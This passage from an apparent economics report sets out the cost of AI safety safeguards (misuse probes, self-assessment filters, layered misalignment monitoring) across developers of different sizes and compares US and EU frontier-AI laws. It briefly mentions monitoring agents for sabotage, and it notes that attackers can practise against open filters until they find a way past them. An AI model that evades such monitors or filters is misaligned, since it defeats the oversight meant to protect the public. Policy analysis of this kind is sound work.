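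Reflection AI could cut the loss from 4.8% to 0.6% by giving the probe a dedicated fifth GPU. But that required 25% more GPUs, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Because the probe is so small, a developer that runs many copies of a model could presumably have several of them share one extra GPU. A developer running only one copy would do better to accept the 4.8% loss.

Safety checks that need a lot of reasoning have brought back the per-unit cost. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's original filters, although OpenAI's system also starts with checks that need little computing. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*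 (2026), probes come first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent and further automated investigation, before staff respond.

Each extra layer adds a term to the formula, so three layers cost c1 + f2·c2 + f3·c3, where f2 and f3 are the shares of activity that reach the second and third layers. Even if the first layer is free, the total will be high if a company has an expensive model closely review a large share of what its agents do. Recognising a question about nerve gas is much easier than telling whether an agent's change to a computer system is sabotage or ordinary maintenance.

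Another way to reuse computation is to have the main model check for misuse. Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to briefly assess whether the conversation is harmful. This is efficient because the model still has the conversation in its working memory and doesn't have to reread it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

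These assessments should improve with each new model, so they depend less on retraining than a probe does, but they are still a per-unit cost. If an assessment took 60 tokens, it would add about 1.3% to the price of the average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 sample, and rereading the stored conversation would add a little more. Because the assessment comes after the response, it helps the company find misuse but can't stop that response.

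### What small developers can borrow

A developer that can't justify $20 million of engineering may be able to use someone else's. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of its Safety Reasoner, in two sizes. Anyone can download the models, modify them and use them in a product without paying OpenAI. The models work from a written policy, so the developer doesn't have to pay to collect thousands of labelled examples and train a classifier on them.

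The developer still has to run the model, which OpenAI says takes a lot of time and computing. Borrowing the model therefore lowers the fixed cost but leaves a high per-unit cost, the opposite of what Anthropic achieved. This makes sense for a small company. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on serving, and checking everything with gpt-oss-safeguard adds 20%. The checks cost $2 million a year, while building a system like Anthropic's would cost $20 million. If a cheap filter escalates only a tenth of the traffic, the bill for gpt-oss-safeguard drops to $200,000 a year.

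OpenAI's Moderation API could serve as the cheap filter for some subjects. It labels content in categories such as hate and self-harm, and it is free to use, so OpenAI bears the per-unit cost. It wouldn't replace a specialised filter for weapons research. A developer that relies on it also has to send its customers' text to a competitor, which some customers may not accept, and would face a new cost if OpenAI withdrew the service or began to charge for it.

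Shared organisations can spread the cost of such tools across many developers. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools and was OpenAI's partner for the release. If 100 small developers used tools that cost $27 million to build, the cost would be $270,000 each, and donors pay it for them. But attackers can also download open filters and practise against them in private until they find a method that works.

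Public test collections reduce the work of evaluation. Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, to set its alarm thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations. Reflection AI tested its probe on CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta. At one setting, the probe caught 79% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. A small developer can run the same tests for little more than the cost of computing.

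Published methods are also free. Reflection AI, for example, trained its probe with a variant of the method in Anthropic's paper. The probe caught 93% of harmful passages in the company's own tests, compared with 73% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model given the same text. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which also raised more false alarms on individual passages. When the researchers replayed attacks that had got past the model's other safeguards, the overall share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attackers had not been able to practise against the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

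The published methods came without the data, which Reflection AI had to collect itself. It used more than a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations. Over half came from deployment, and the rest from automated attacks and outside suppliers. Alfano and colleagues found that detection was still improving as they reached a million passages. A company with more customers has more conversations to learn from, so it can build a better probe from the same published method.

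Software for connecting a probe to a live model is becoming easier to find. The task is complicated because a server processes text from many customers together and the probe must keep their activations apart. Reflection AI has published instructions for two widely used serving programs. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a software library that connects probes to live models and can stop an answer when a probe flags a problem. The library doesn't include trained probes, so developers have to supply their own.

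A small developer must also set its own alarm thresholds, which takes harmless examples from the kind of work its customers do. In one of the settings in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, 23 independent harmless examples were too few to set any threshold with confidence. In another, a threshold chosen using 100 examples was meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases but flagged 19% in the test. At the same threshold, Reflection AI's probe raised false alarms in 0.6% of ordinary programming sessions but 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations. A developer couldn't refuse that many legitimate customers, so it would need a second check, and gpt-oss-safeguard might be good enough for that.

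Testing by people probably costs less than the engineering. At $100 an hour, the 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's system would cost about $170,000, plus rewards for any flaws they found. For a developer with a $10 million serving bill, that is still 1.7% of the bill each time it repeats the testing. The developer must also pay someone to investigate alarms and close accounts.

Filters are only part of protecting a model against misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring as one of five main practices. The others are removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to behave safely, controlling who has access to it, and testing it before release. A developer that borrows a filter would still have to pay for these other four separately.

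## How heavy is the same safety programme for developers of different sizes?

A safety programme that costs $300 million a year would take less than 1% of Anthropic's current revenue. At MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese developers, it would cost more than their annual revenue. Filters that check each request should in theory take the same share of revenue at any size, but they may also take a larger share at small developers, because MiniMax and Z.AI keep much less of each sale after paying for computing.

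### What developers earn and spend

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion and its computing costs at $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue.

Anthropic added third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue rose to $16,956 million, slightly more than the figure Mowshowitz gave before the update. Computing costs rose faster, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts them at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. Anthropic spent about $5 billion of that on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts.

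*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts for that year became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI has grown since, so a fixed programme would now take a smaller share of its revenue than these figures imply.

The two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, are listed in Hong Kong and publish results every six months. Each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports its revenue, which was $116.6 million for MiniMax and about $142 million for Z.AI. The table below shows what share of each company's revenue a programme costing $300 million a year would take, using $150 million for half-year results and $75 million for quarterly results.

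| Developer and period | Revenue | Share taken by the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 6.5% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 2.3% |
| Z.AI, first half of 2026 | $142 million | 106% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | 129% |

Anthropic's real safety budget has surely grown too, but a developer growing this fast can multiply its budget several times and still spend a smaller share of its revenue on safety.

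### An illustrative programme at three sizes

Suppose that three hypothetical developers each spend $300 million a year on fixed safety costs and 30% of their revenue on serving customers. The $300 million would pay for 300 people at $1 million each, the same guess as for Anthropic's safety staff. Filters add a per-unit cost, which as a share of revenue is the filter overhead multiplied by 30%. This is 7.1% of revenue using Anthropic's 2025 overhead estimate of 23.7%, and 0.3% using its newer figure of about 1%.

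| Yearly revenue | Fixed part | Total with 23.7% overhead | Total with 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.75% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| $2 billion | 15% | 22.1% | 15.3% |
| $100 million | 300% | 307% | 300% |

With the expensive filters, fixed costs exceed per-unit costs for developers with revenue below about $4.2 billion ($300 million divided by 7.1%). With the cheap filters, fixed costs are larger until revenue reaches $100 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026, so its fixed costs would still be slightly larger with the cheap filters.

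Cheaper filters lower every developer's burden but widen the relative gap between large and small developers. With a 23.7% overhead, the smallest developer's burden is 39 times the largest one's. With a 1% overhead, it is nearly 290 times the largest one's, because the fixed cost is almost all that remains.

A cost that is a small share of revenue can still take most of a company's profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue. If serving took 30% of revenue, an overhead of 23.7% on serving costs instead of 1% would have cost it another $787 million, about four fifths of that profit. The fixed programme would have cost $75 million for the quarter, less than a twelfth of the profit.

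### Which assumption matters most?

That depends on the developer's size. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the example with a 23.7% overhead.

| Assumption changed | $40 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 22.1% | 307% |
| Programme costs $150 million | 7.5% | 14.6% | 157% |
| Programme costs $600 million | 8.6% | 37.1% | 607% |
| Serving takes 15% of revenue | 4.3% | 18.6% | 304% |
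| Serving takes 60% of revenue | 15.0% | 29.2% | 314% |
| Overhead is 1% | 1.1% | 15.3% | 300% |

The largest developer's burden depends most on the filter overhead, followed by the cost of serving. Doubling the cost of the fixed programme adds less than one percentage point to that burden. For the two smaller developers, the cost of the fixed programme matters most, and at $100 million of revenue nothing else makes much difference.

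The $300 million may be too low for Anthropic. Its safety research could have used up to $580 million of computing in half a year, by the rough limit calculated earlier. But even a programme of $1 billion a year would take only 1.5% of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

The 30% figure for serving customers is less certain and matters more. Anthropic's computing bill covers research and training as well as serving customers, and the company doesn't publish the split. If serving customers took 30% of revenue in the second quarter, it made up 62% of the bill. If it took the whole bill, a 23.7% overhead would have cost 11.4% of revenue in the second quarter and 13.8% in the third. Those are upper limits, because some of the computing was used for research.

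Price cuts also raise the per-unit burden. If a developer cuts prices by 20% and its costs stay the same, serving rises from 30% of revenue to 37.5%, and a 23.7% overhead on serving rises from 7.1% of revenue to 8.9%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is twice the yearly cost of the illustrative programme.

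How a company counts revenue makes a smaller difference. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Anthropic records these sales gross, so its revenue includes the cloud companies' cut (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). If they kept 20% of these sales, which is only a guess, Anthropic's net revenue would be about 8% lower, and a burden of 0.75% would become 0.82%.

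### Filters when margins are thin

The example assumes that serving takes the same share of revenue at every size. At MiniMax, the cost of sales was 82% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which left a gross profit of $20.8 million. If that cost was all for serving and included no filters, a 23.7% overhead would have added $22.7 million to it and turned the gross profit into a small loss.

Z.AI is in a slightly better position. Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* reports a gross margin of 24.6% for its business selling online access to models. Filters with a 23.7% overhead would take about 18% of that revenue, leaving a gross margin of less than 7%. The same overhead would therefore cost these two developers between 18% and 20% of revenue, compared with 7.1% for the illustrative large developer.

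Small size probably isn't the only cause. Z.AI competes partly on price, and it sells its newest inexpensive model at a tenth of the price of an earlier one. Margins can also improve quickly. MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9% in a year. In the last quarter of 2025, even Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

With a 1% overhead, filters would cost either company only about 0.8% of its revenue. MiniMax may be large enough to justify building such filters itself. Its cost of sales is about $192 million a year at its first-half pace, so the $20 million of engineering assumed earlier would pay for itself in less than six months.

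The fixed programme is harder to afford. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), so a $300 million safety programme would have cost more than all its research. It has since spent $297 million on research in six months, about two and a half times its revenue. Investors are willing to fund spending that sales can't cover, at least when they expect it to produce a better model.

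Their money would run out sooner, though. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June 2026, and an adjusted loss of $293 million for the half-year. If it kept losing money at that rate, the cash would last about 27 months, or about 18 with the safety programme added. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, so a year of the same programme would cost 0.2% of that.

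Lower pay at MiniMax reduces the difference somewhat. Its 568 employees cost it about $240,000 each a year, including shares, compared with the $1 million per employee assumed for the programme. At MiniMax's rates, 300 safety staff would cost about $73 million a year, or 31% of its revenue, and would equal more than half of its current workforce.

### Does a small developer need the same programme?

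Many small developers could manage with a much smaller safety programme. If a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a few quick tests can show it, and the developer doesn't need expensive filters for those subjects. A developer can also start from a model that someone else has trained and tested. For example, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor still has to check what its own training changed, and it benefits only from whatever safety work Moonshot did.

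A developer with low revenue can still have a strong model. In the first half of 2026, Z.AI earned less than 1% of what Anthropic did, but its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a related test, it came third behind those two. If a safeguard is needed because of the danger of a cyberattack, Z.AI needs roughly the same one as its much larger rivals.

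Releasing a model openly changes who pays for filters. When the American firm Fireworks sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, Moonshot can't filter the requests, so Fireworks has to pay for filtering or leave it out. The original developer still has reason to test the model carefully before release, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

Large developers do have more to protect. Anthropic sells a chat service, a programming agent, a security tool and direct access to its models, and a safeguard that works in one product may need new tests in another. It also has around 40 million smaller customers and more than 11,900 that each spend at least $100,000 a year. More customers bring more misuse for staff to investigate, and a well-known company probably attracts more people who try to break its safeguards for fun. But serious attackers are likely to choose whichever capable model is easiest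 to misuse, which may well come from a small developer with few filters.

Customers who break the rules can also provide a noticeable part of a developer's income. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7–2.3 billion. Some of these violations may have nothing to do with safety. Removing all these customers would have saved the computing they used, so with serving costs at 30% of revenue, Anthropic would have lost a net $1.2–1.6 billion, at least four times the yearly cost of the illustrative programme.

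A small developer can have many users and little revenue. Z.AI had more than 5.8 million business and developer users at the end of June, and its first-half revenue was equivalent to about $49 per user a year. Anthropic earned about $880 per customer over twelve months. If checking each user's identity cost $1, the checks would cost Z.AI 2% of a year's revenue and Anthropic 0.1%. The two companies may count users differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

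The burden on smaller developers therefore depends heavily on how steeply the need for safety work rises with revenue. The next table assumes that a developer with revenue of $40 billion needs a $300 million programme, then applies three different rules to smaller companies.

| How the programme grows | $40 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.75% | 15% | 300% |
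| With the square root of revenue | 0.75% | 3.4% | 15% |
| In proportion to revenue | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

For the smallest developer, the programme would cost $300 million under the first rule, $15 million under the second and $750,000 under the third. Testing for dangerous capabilities is closest to the first rule if the developers' models are equally capable. Investigating suspicious accounts is closer to the third. The square-root rule comes from Tsoy's model, which excludes catastrophic risks.

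None of the three fits a whole programme well. A small developer with a frontier model might manage with far less than $300 million if it copied published methods and left basic research to others. But $750,000 would not pay for one researcher at the salary assumed here, so it would need to spend a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic does.

### What the accounts leave out

None of these companies' published figures separates safety from other spending. MiniMax, for example, divides its operating costs into cost of sales, selling and distribution, administration, and research and development. The cost of running a filter presumably falls under cost of sales and a safety researcher's salary under research and development, but outsiders can't tell how large either is. The $300 million programme therefore can't be checked against any real one, and two developers with identical accounts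 could be doing very different amounts of safety work.

The cost of serving is nearly as hard to find. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's filing doesn't give the number of tokens its models processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted computing is in use. They compare this with oil and gas producers, which US rules require to report their output, average price and average production cost. With similar figures from AI developers, an outsider could divide the serving cost per token by the revenue per token and multiply by the filter overhead. That would replace the 30% guess with a figure based on each company's own data.

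Even then, comparing costs across years would require care. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost when the capacity became available. It now leases more of the equipment directly and spreads the cost over several years. This change alone could raise or lower its reported computing cost per token, so a filter could seem cheaper or more expensive while doing the same work.

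Investors also have little information about how much Anthropic intends to spend on safety. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty lets its directors spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but doesn't specify how much. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic downplays how much it is willing to spend on safety.

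## Do safety rules favour large developers?

A rule that costs every company the same amount takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. In other industries, such rules have tended to help large or established firms, though often only modestly. American AI laws try to avoid this by reserving their most expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That protects small developers, but it leaves those just above that threshold with the heaviest burden relative to revenue. The EU bases its main threshold on computing power instead, so its stricter duties can apply to a developer that earns very little.

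### Cement plants and the cost of entry

Some of the best evidence on fixed costs comes from the cement industry. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American Portland cement plants using data from 1980 to 1999. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cement plants to have operating permits, and new plants also had to go through environmental certification and testing. Industry sources estimated that certification and testing added $5–10 million to the cost of a new plant. The government took another 12 years to finalise its limits on the newly regulated pollutants, so during the study period the amendments raised fixed costs but not the cost of making each ton of cement. The most important increase in fixed costs affected only newcomers.

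Ryan counted 15 entries into the industry before the amendments and only four after them. Other conditions also changed in those years, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the law caused it. Ryan built a model in which companies decide whether to open, expand or close plants while anticipating their rivals' decisions. He estimated the costs that best explained what companies did before and after 1990, then simulated markets with the old and new costs of entry. The estimated average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while other costs hardly changed.

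That increase of about $40 million is at least four times the industry's own estimate. Its margin of error is wide, so the true increase may be much closer to $10 million. But the higher figure could also include the costs of delays and legal risks, which a list of fees would leave out.

In the simulation of a typical market, two established companies faced two possible newcomers. With the higher cost of entry, the market had four competitors 40% less often. The price rose by about 2%, and customers lost about $63 million over time. The companies that never entered also lost, while the largest company's profit rose by $33 million, or 6%. That company had to pay for a permit too, but the law left it better off as long as the permit cost less than $33 million. Ryan estimates the net national loss at $810 million or more, not counting the benefits of cleaner air, which were the purpose of the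 law.

AI development resembles the cement industry in that entry is expensive and a few companies hold most of the market. However, the certification applied only to new plants, while AI laws apply to each new model, so established developers pay as well. Ryan also assumed that demand for cement wasn't growing, whereas an AI developer that pays a few million dollars to enter can hope to spread the cost over much larger sales within a year or two. His result would apply best to a licence that established developers already held and newcomers had to obtain.

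### Compliance staff at firms of different sizes

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measured compliance costs across the whole economy. The researchers used a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records workers' jobs and wages. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then calculated the share of each firm's wages that pays for such tasks. The average share ranged from 1.34% to 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined regulation. The higher figure includes work on taxes.

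The share that firms spend on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees and then falls, whereas a purely fixed cost would make it fall steadily as firms grow. At about that size, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues find evidence that the rise occurs because many rules exempt small firms, and that the fall occurs partly because large firms can hire specialists who handle compliance more efficiently. The share of compliance work done by specialists is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. The researchers found no sign that gentler enforcement explains the low burden on small firms.

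Medium-sized firms therefore bear the heaviest burden for their size, because they have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet comply as efficiently as the largest firms. The difference in money is modest, though. If the largest firms spent 1.5% of their wages on compliance, a firm with 500 employees would spend about 1.8%.

The study combines all kinds of regulation, so it can't separate rules that raise fixed costs from rules that raise per-unit costs. It also covers only existing firms' own staff and equipment. It leaves out outside lawyers, the one-time cost of learning the rules, and companies that the rules kept from starting, so newcomers may well bear a heavier burden than it suggests.

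AI laws also exempt small developers, so their burden will probably rise and then fall with developer size, as the burden of regulation does for American firms generally. But the number of employees is a poor guide to where the burden will peak. MiniMax has 568 employees, close to the size at which American firms bear the heaviest burden, yet its revenue is well below the $500 million threshold in American AI laws.

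### The EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how companies collect, store and use personal data. Jiménez Hernández points out in a presentation on the GDPR's costs that it has no minimum size threshold. It therefore gives some idea of what happens when small firms have to follow the same law as large ones.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared EU firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records on tens of thousands of firms from a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, relative to the American firms. From these changes, the researchers inferred that the law had raised the cost of storing data by 22.4% on average.

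This is a per-unit cost, because a firm pays more for each gigabyte it keeps. It was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth, although simple theory predicts the same percentage for all firms. The researchers suggest that larger firms may have better resources for compliance. Safety filters follow the same pattern, since a large developer can pay for engineering that makes each check cheaper.

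Data was only a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate increases of 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software. These estimates exclude multinational companies and assume that EU and American firms would otherwise have followed the same trends.

They also exclude fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer. Surveys the researchers cite put the cost of compliance at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. At those figures, a business with $50 million in revenue would spend 3.4% of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.35%.

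A similar rule for AI could be far more expensive, because computing is a developer's largest cost. If a rule raised the cost of serving customers by 22.4%, a developer that spends 30% of its revenue on serving them would have to spend another 6.7% of its revenue.

A law can also favour large firms by changing what their customers choose. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and counting visitors, and many of these vendors collect personal data. The researchers visited each site repeatedly through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors it used.

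One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They mostly kept the largest ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to others, and smaller vendors lost. Each extra vendor brought legal risk and paperwork however many people visited the site, so the law's cost to a website was closer to fixed than per-unit, and websites could easily reduce it by dropping small vendors.

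Most of this effect was temporary. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less cautious when they saw little enforcement. The number of vendors had also been growing for years, which makes the long-run effect hard to measure. Johnson and colleagues consider their estimate for the first week the most reliable.

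Businesses that buy AI could behave like these websites. A hospital or bank worried about legal risk may choose a well-known developer with a large compliance department, even if the law exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The exemption could then hurt a small developer, because it would have no audit to show cautious customers unless it volunteered for one and paid the cost that the law had spared it.

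### What American AI laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, set the pattern for other states. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with any companies under common control, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

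The computing threshold by itself excludes most small companies. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^26 calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. The cost will fall as chips improve, so the same threshold will gradually cover smaller companies. To account for this, California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

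The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, then switched to revenue when it amended the law. This reduced the number of companies with the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

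Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, with some duties starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It has the same $500 million threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

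The main duties divide as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers in all three states | Fixed |
| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers | Per-release |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large developers | Per-release |
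| Report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | All frontier developers | Grows with the number of incidents |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers in California and New York | Fixed |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large developers in New York (Illinois also requires a filing and charges fees and assessments) | Fixed |
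| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Large developers in Illinois | Fixed |

The basic report is short, with a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a few similar facts. A developer can include these in the documentation it already publishes with a model. If an employee who costs $1 million a year spent ten working days on the report, it would cost about $40,000, or 0.03% of the $140 million training cost. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, and the section of its law on fines for broken duties mentions only large developers.

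The audit is probably the most expensive formal duty. Of the three states, only Illinois requires it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines whether the developer has followed the law's requirements for its safety framework. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The amount of work depends little on how many customers the developer has, though the auditor has more to check at a company with many models and safeguards.

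None of the duties in the table requires a filter on each request. But a large developer in California or New York must describe in its framework how it reduces catastrophic risks, and then comply with what it has written. If it promises there to filter every request, a voluntary per-unit cost becomes a legal duty. It can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Two rivals can also face very different legally required costs, depending on what each one wrote.

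### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of the developer's revenue. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip the first two unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties mostly impose per-release costs. The documentation goes to regulators on request, whereas the American reports are public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also notes.

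A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its provider must then test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and reaching it would cost about $14 million under the same assumptions about chips. A well-funded start-up could easily spend that much before it had any customers.

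The Act softens this in two ways. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the amount of computing used to train it. The Act's preamble also calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply without excessive cost. How much these help will depend on how the European Commission applies them.

Fines also affect large and small developers differently. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with less than €500 million in revenue, €15 million is the higher figure, so one with €100 million could be fined 15% of its revenue. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that size could worry a small company, but a large one would care more about the bad publicity.

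### What compliance might cost

Few estimates of what these laws cost developers have been published. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or around 4% of its value. The estimate covered products such as software for sorting job applications. It is little help here because it was made before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models.

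The Californian and New York laws don't give a figure either. New York plans to recover its regulator's expenses from large developers in "pro rata shares", but the provision doesn't specify what the shares will be based on. Suppose the regulator costs $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally. Each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.0025% for one earning $40 billion. If the shares were proportional to revenue, every developer would pay the same percentage of it.

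For a rough idea of the total, suppose that the duties on large developers cost $5 million a year. That would pay for four employees at $1 million each, plus $1 million for auditors and fees.

| Yearly revenue | Cost of the duties | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | 0% |
| $501 million | $5 million | 1.0% |
| $2 billion | $5 million | 0.25% |
| $40 billion | $5 million | 0.01% |

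The share jumps at the threshold and then falls, much as it does in the data on compliance staff. Even at its highest, it is small compared with the cost of safety work. For a developer just above the threshold, the $300 million safety programme in the earlier example would cost 60% of revenue. The laws don't require a programme of that size, because they largely let each developer decide how much testing and protection to promise in its framework.

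The $5 million figure could therefore be much too low if regulators or courts expected every large developer to match the practices of the richest ones. California's law already requires a framework to explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If that consensus came to include a large research team and expensive red-teaming, the burden would be heaviest for the smallest of the large developers.

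### The case that the rules protect incumbents

Economists often suspect that regulation reduces competition, and in AI they have some reason to. According to the findings in California's law, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks as standard practice. The law therefore adds little to their costs, while a new rival has to develop a framework from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI already admit outside assessors, so the audit in Illinois should also be a smaller change for them than for a new rival.

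Having several laws makes this worse, because each has its own forms, deadlines and definitions, and learning them is a fixed cost. Trebbi and colleagues found that companies operating in more than one state spend a larger share of their wage bill on compliance than single-state companies of the same size. Unlike a cement company, a developer that sells over the internet usually can't stay in one state. California and New York reduce the duplication slightly by letting their agencies accept serious-incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

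Supporters of the laws can reply that the thresholds put most of the cost on the companies best able to bear it. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A developer that stays below 10^26 calculations has none of the duties in the table, and a developer that exceeds that threshold but has revenue below $500 million has only the lighter ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the revenue threshold as targeting the largest AI companies.

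The reply seems stronger for the American laws as they stand. A company that can spend $140 million on training a model is unlikely to quit because it has to produce a short report, and the additional duties apply only after its revenue passes $500 million. Those duties also don't put large developers at much of a disadvantage against smaller rivals, because a fixed cost usually doesn't change what a company charges. The laws probably have little effect on competition in either direction.

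That judgement is based on the content of the laws rather than on measured results. California's law has applied only since January 2026, whereas Ryan needed two decades of data to study cement. The judgement would change if lawmakers required approval before each release. Training a model could then become much riskier for a newcomer, which might spend $140 million and have nothing to sell while it waited for approval, but an established developer could keep selling its existing models.

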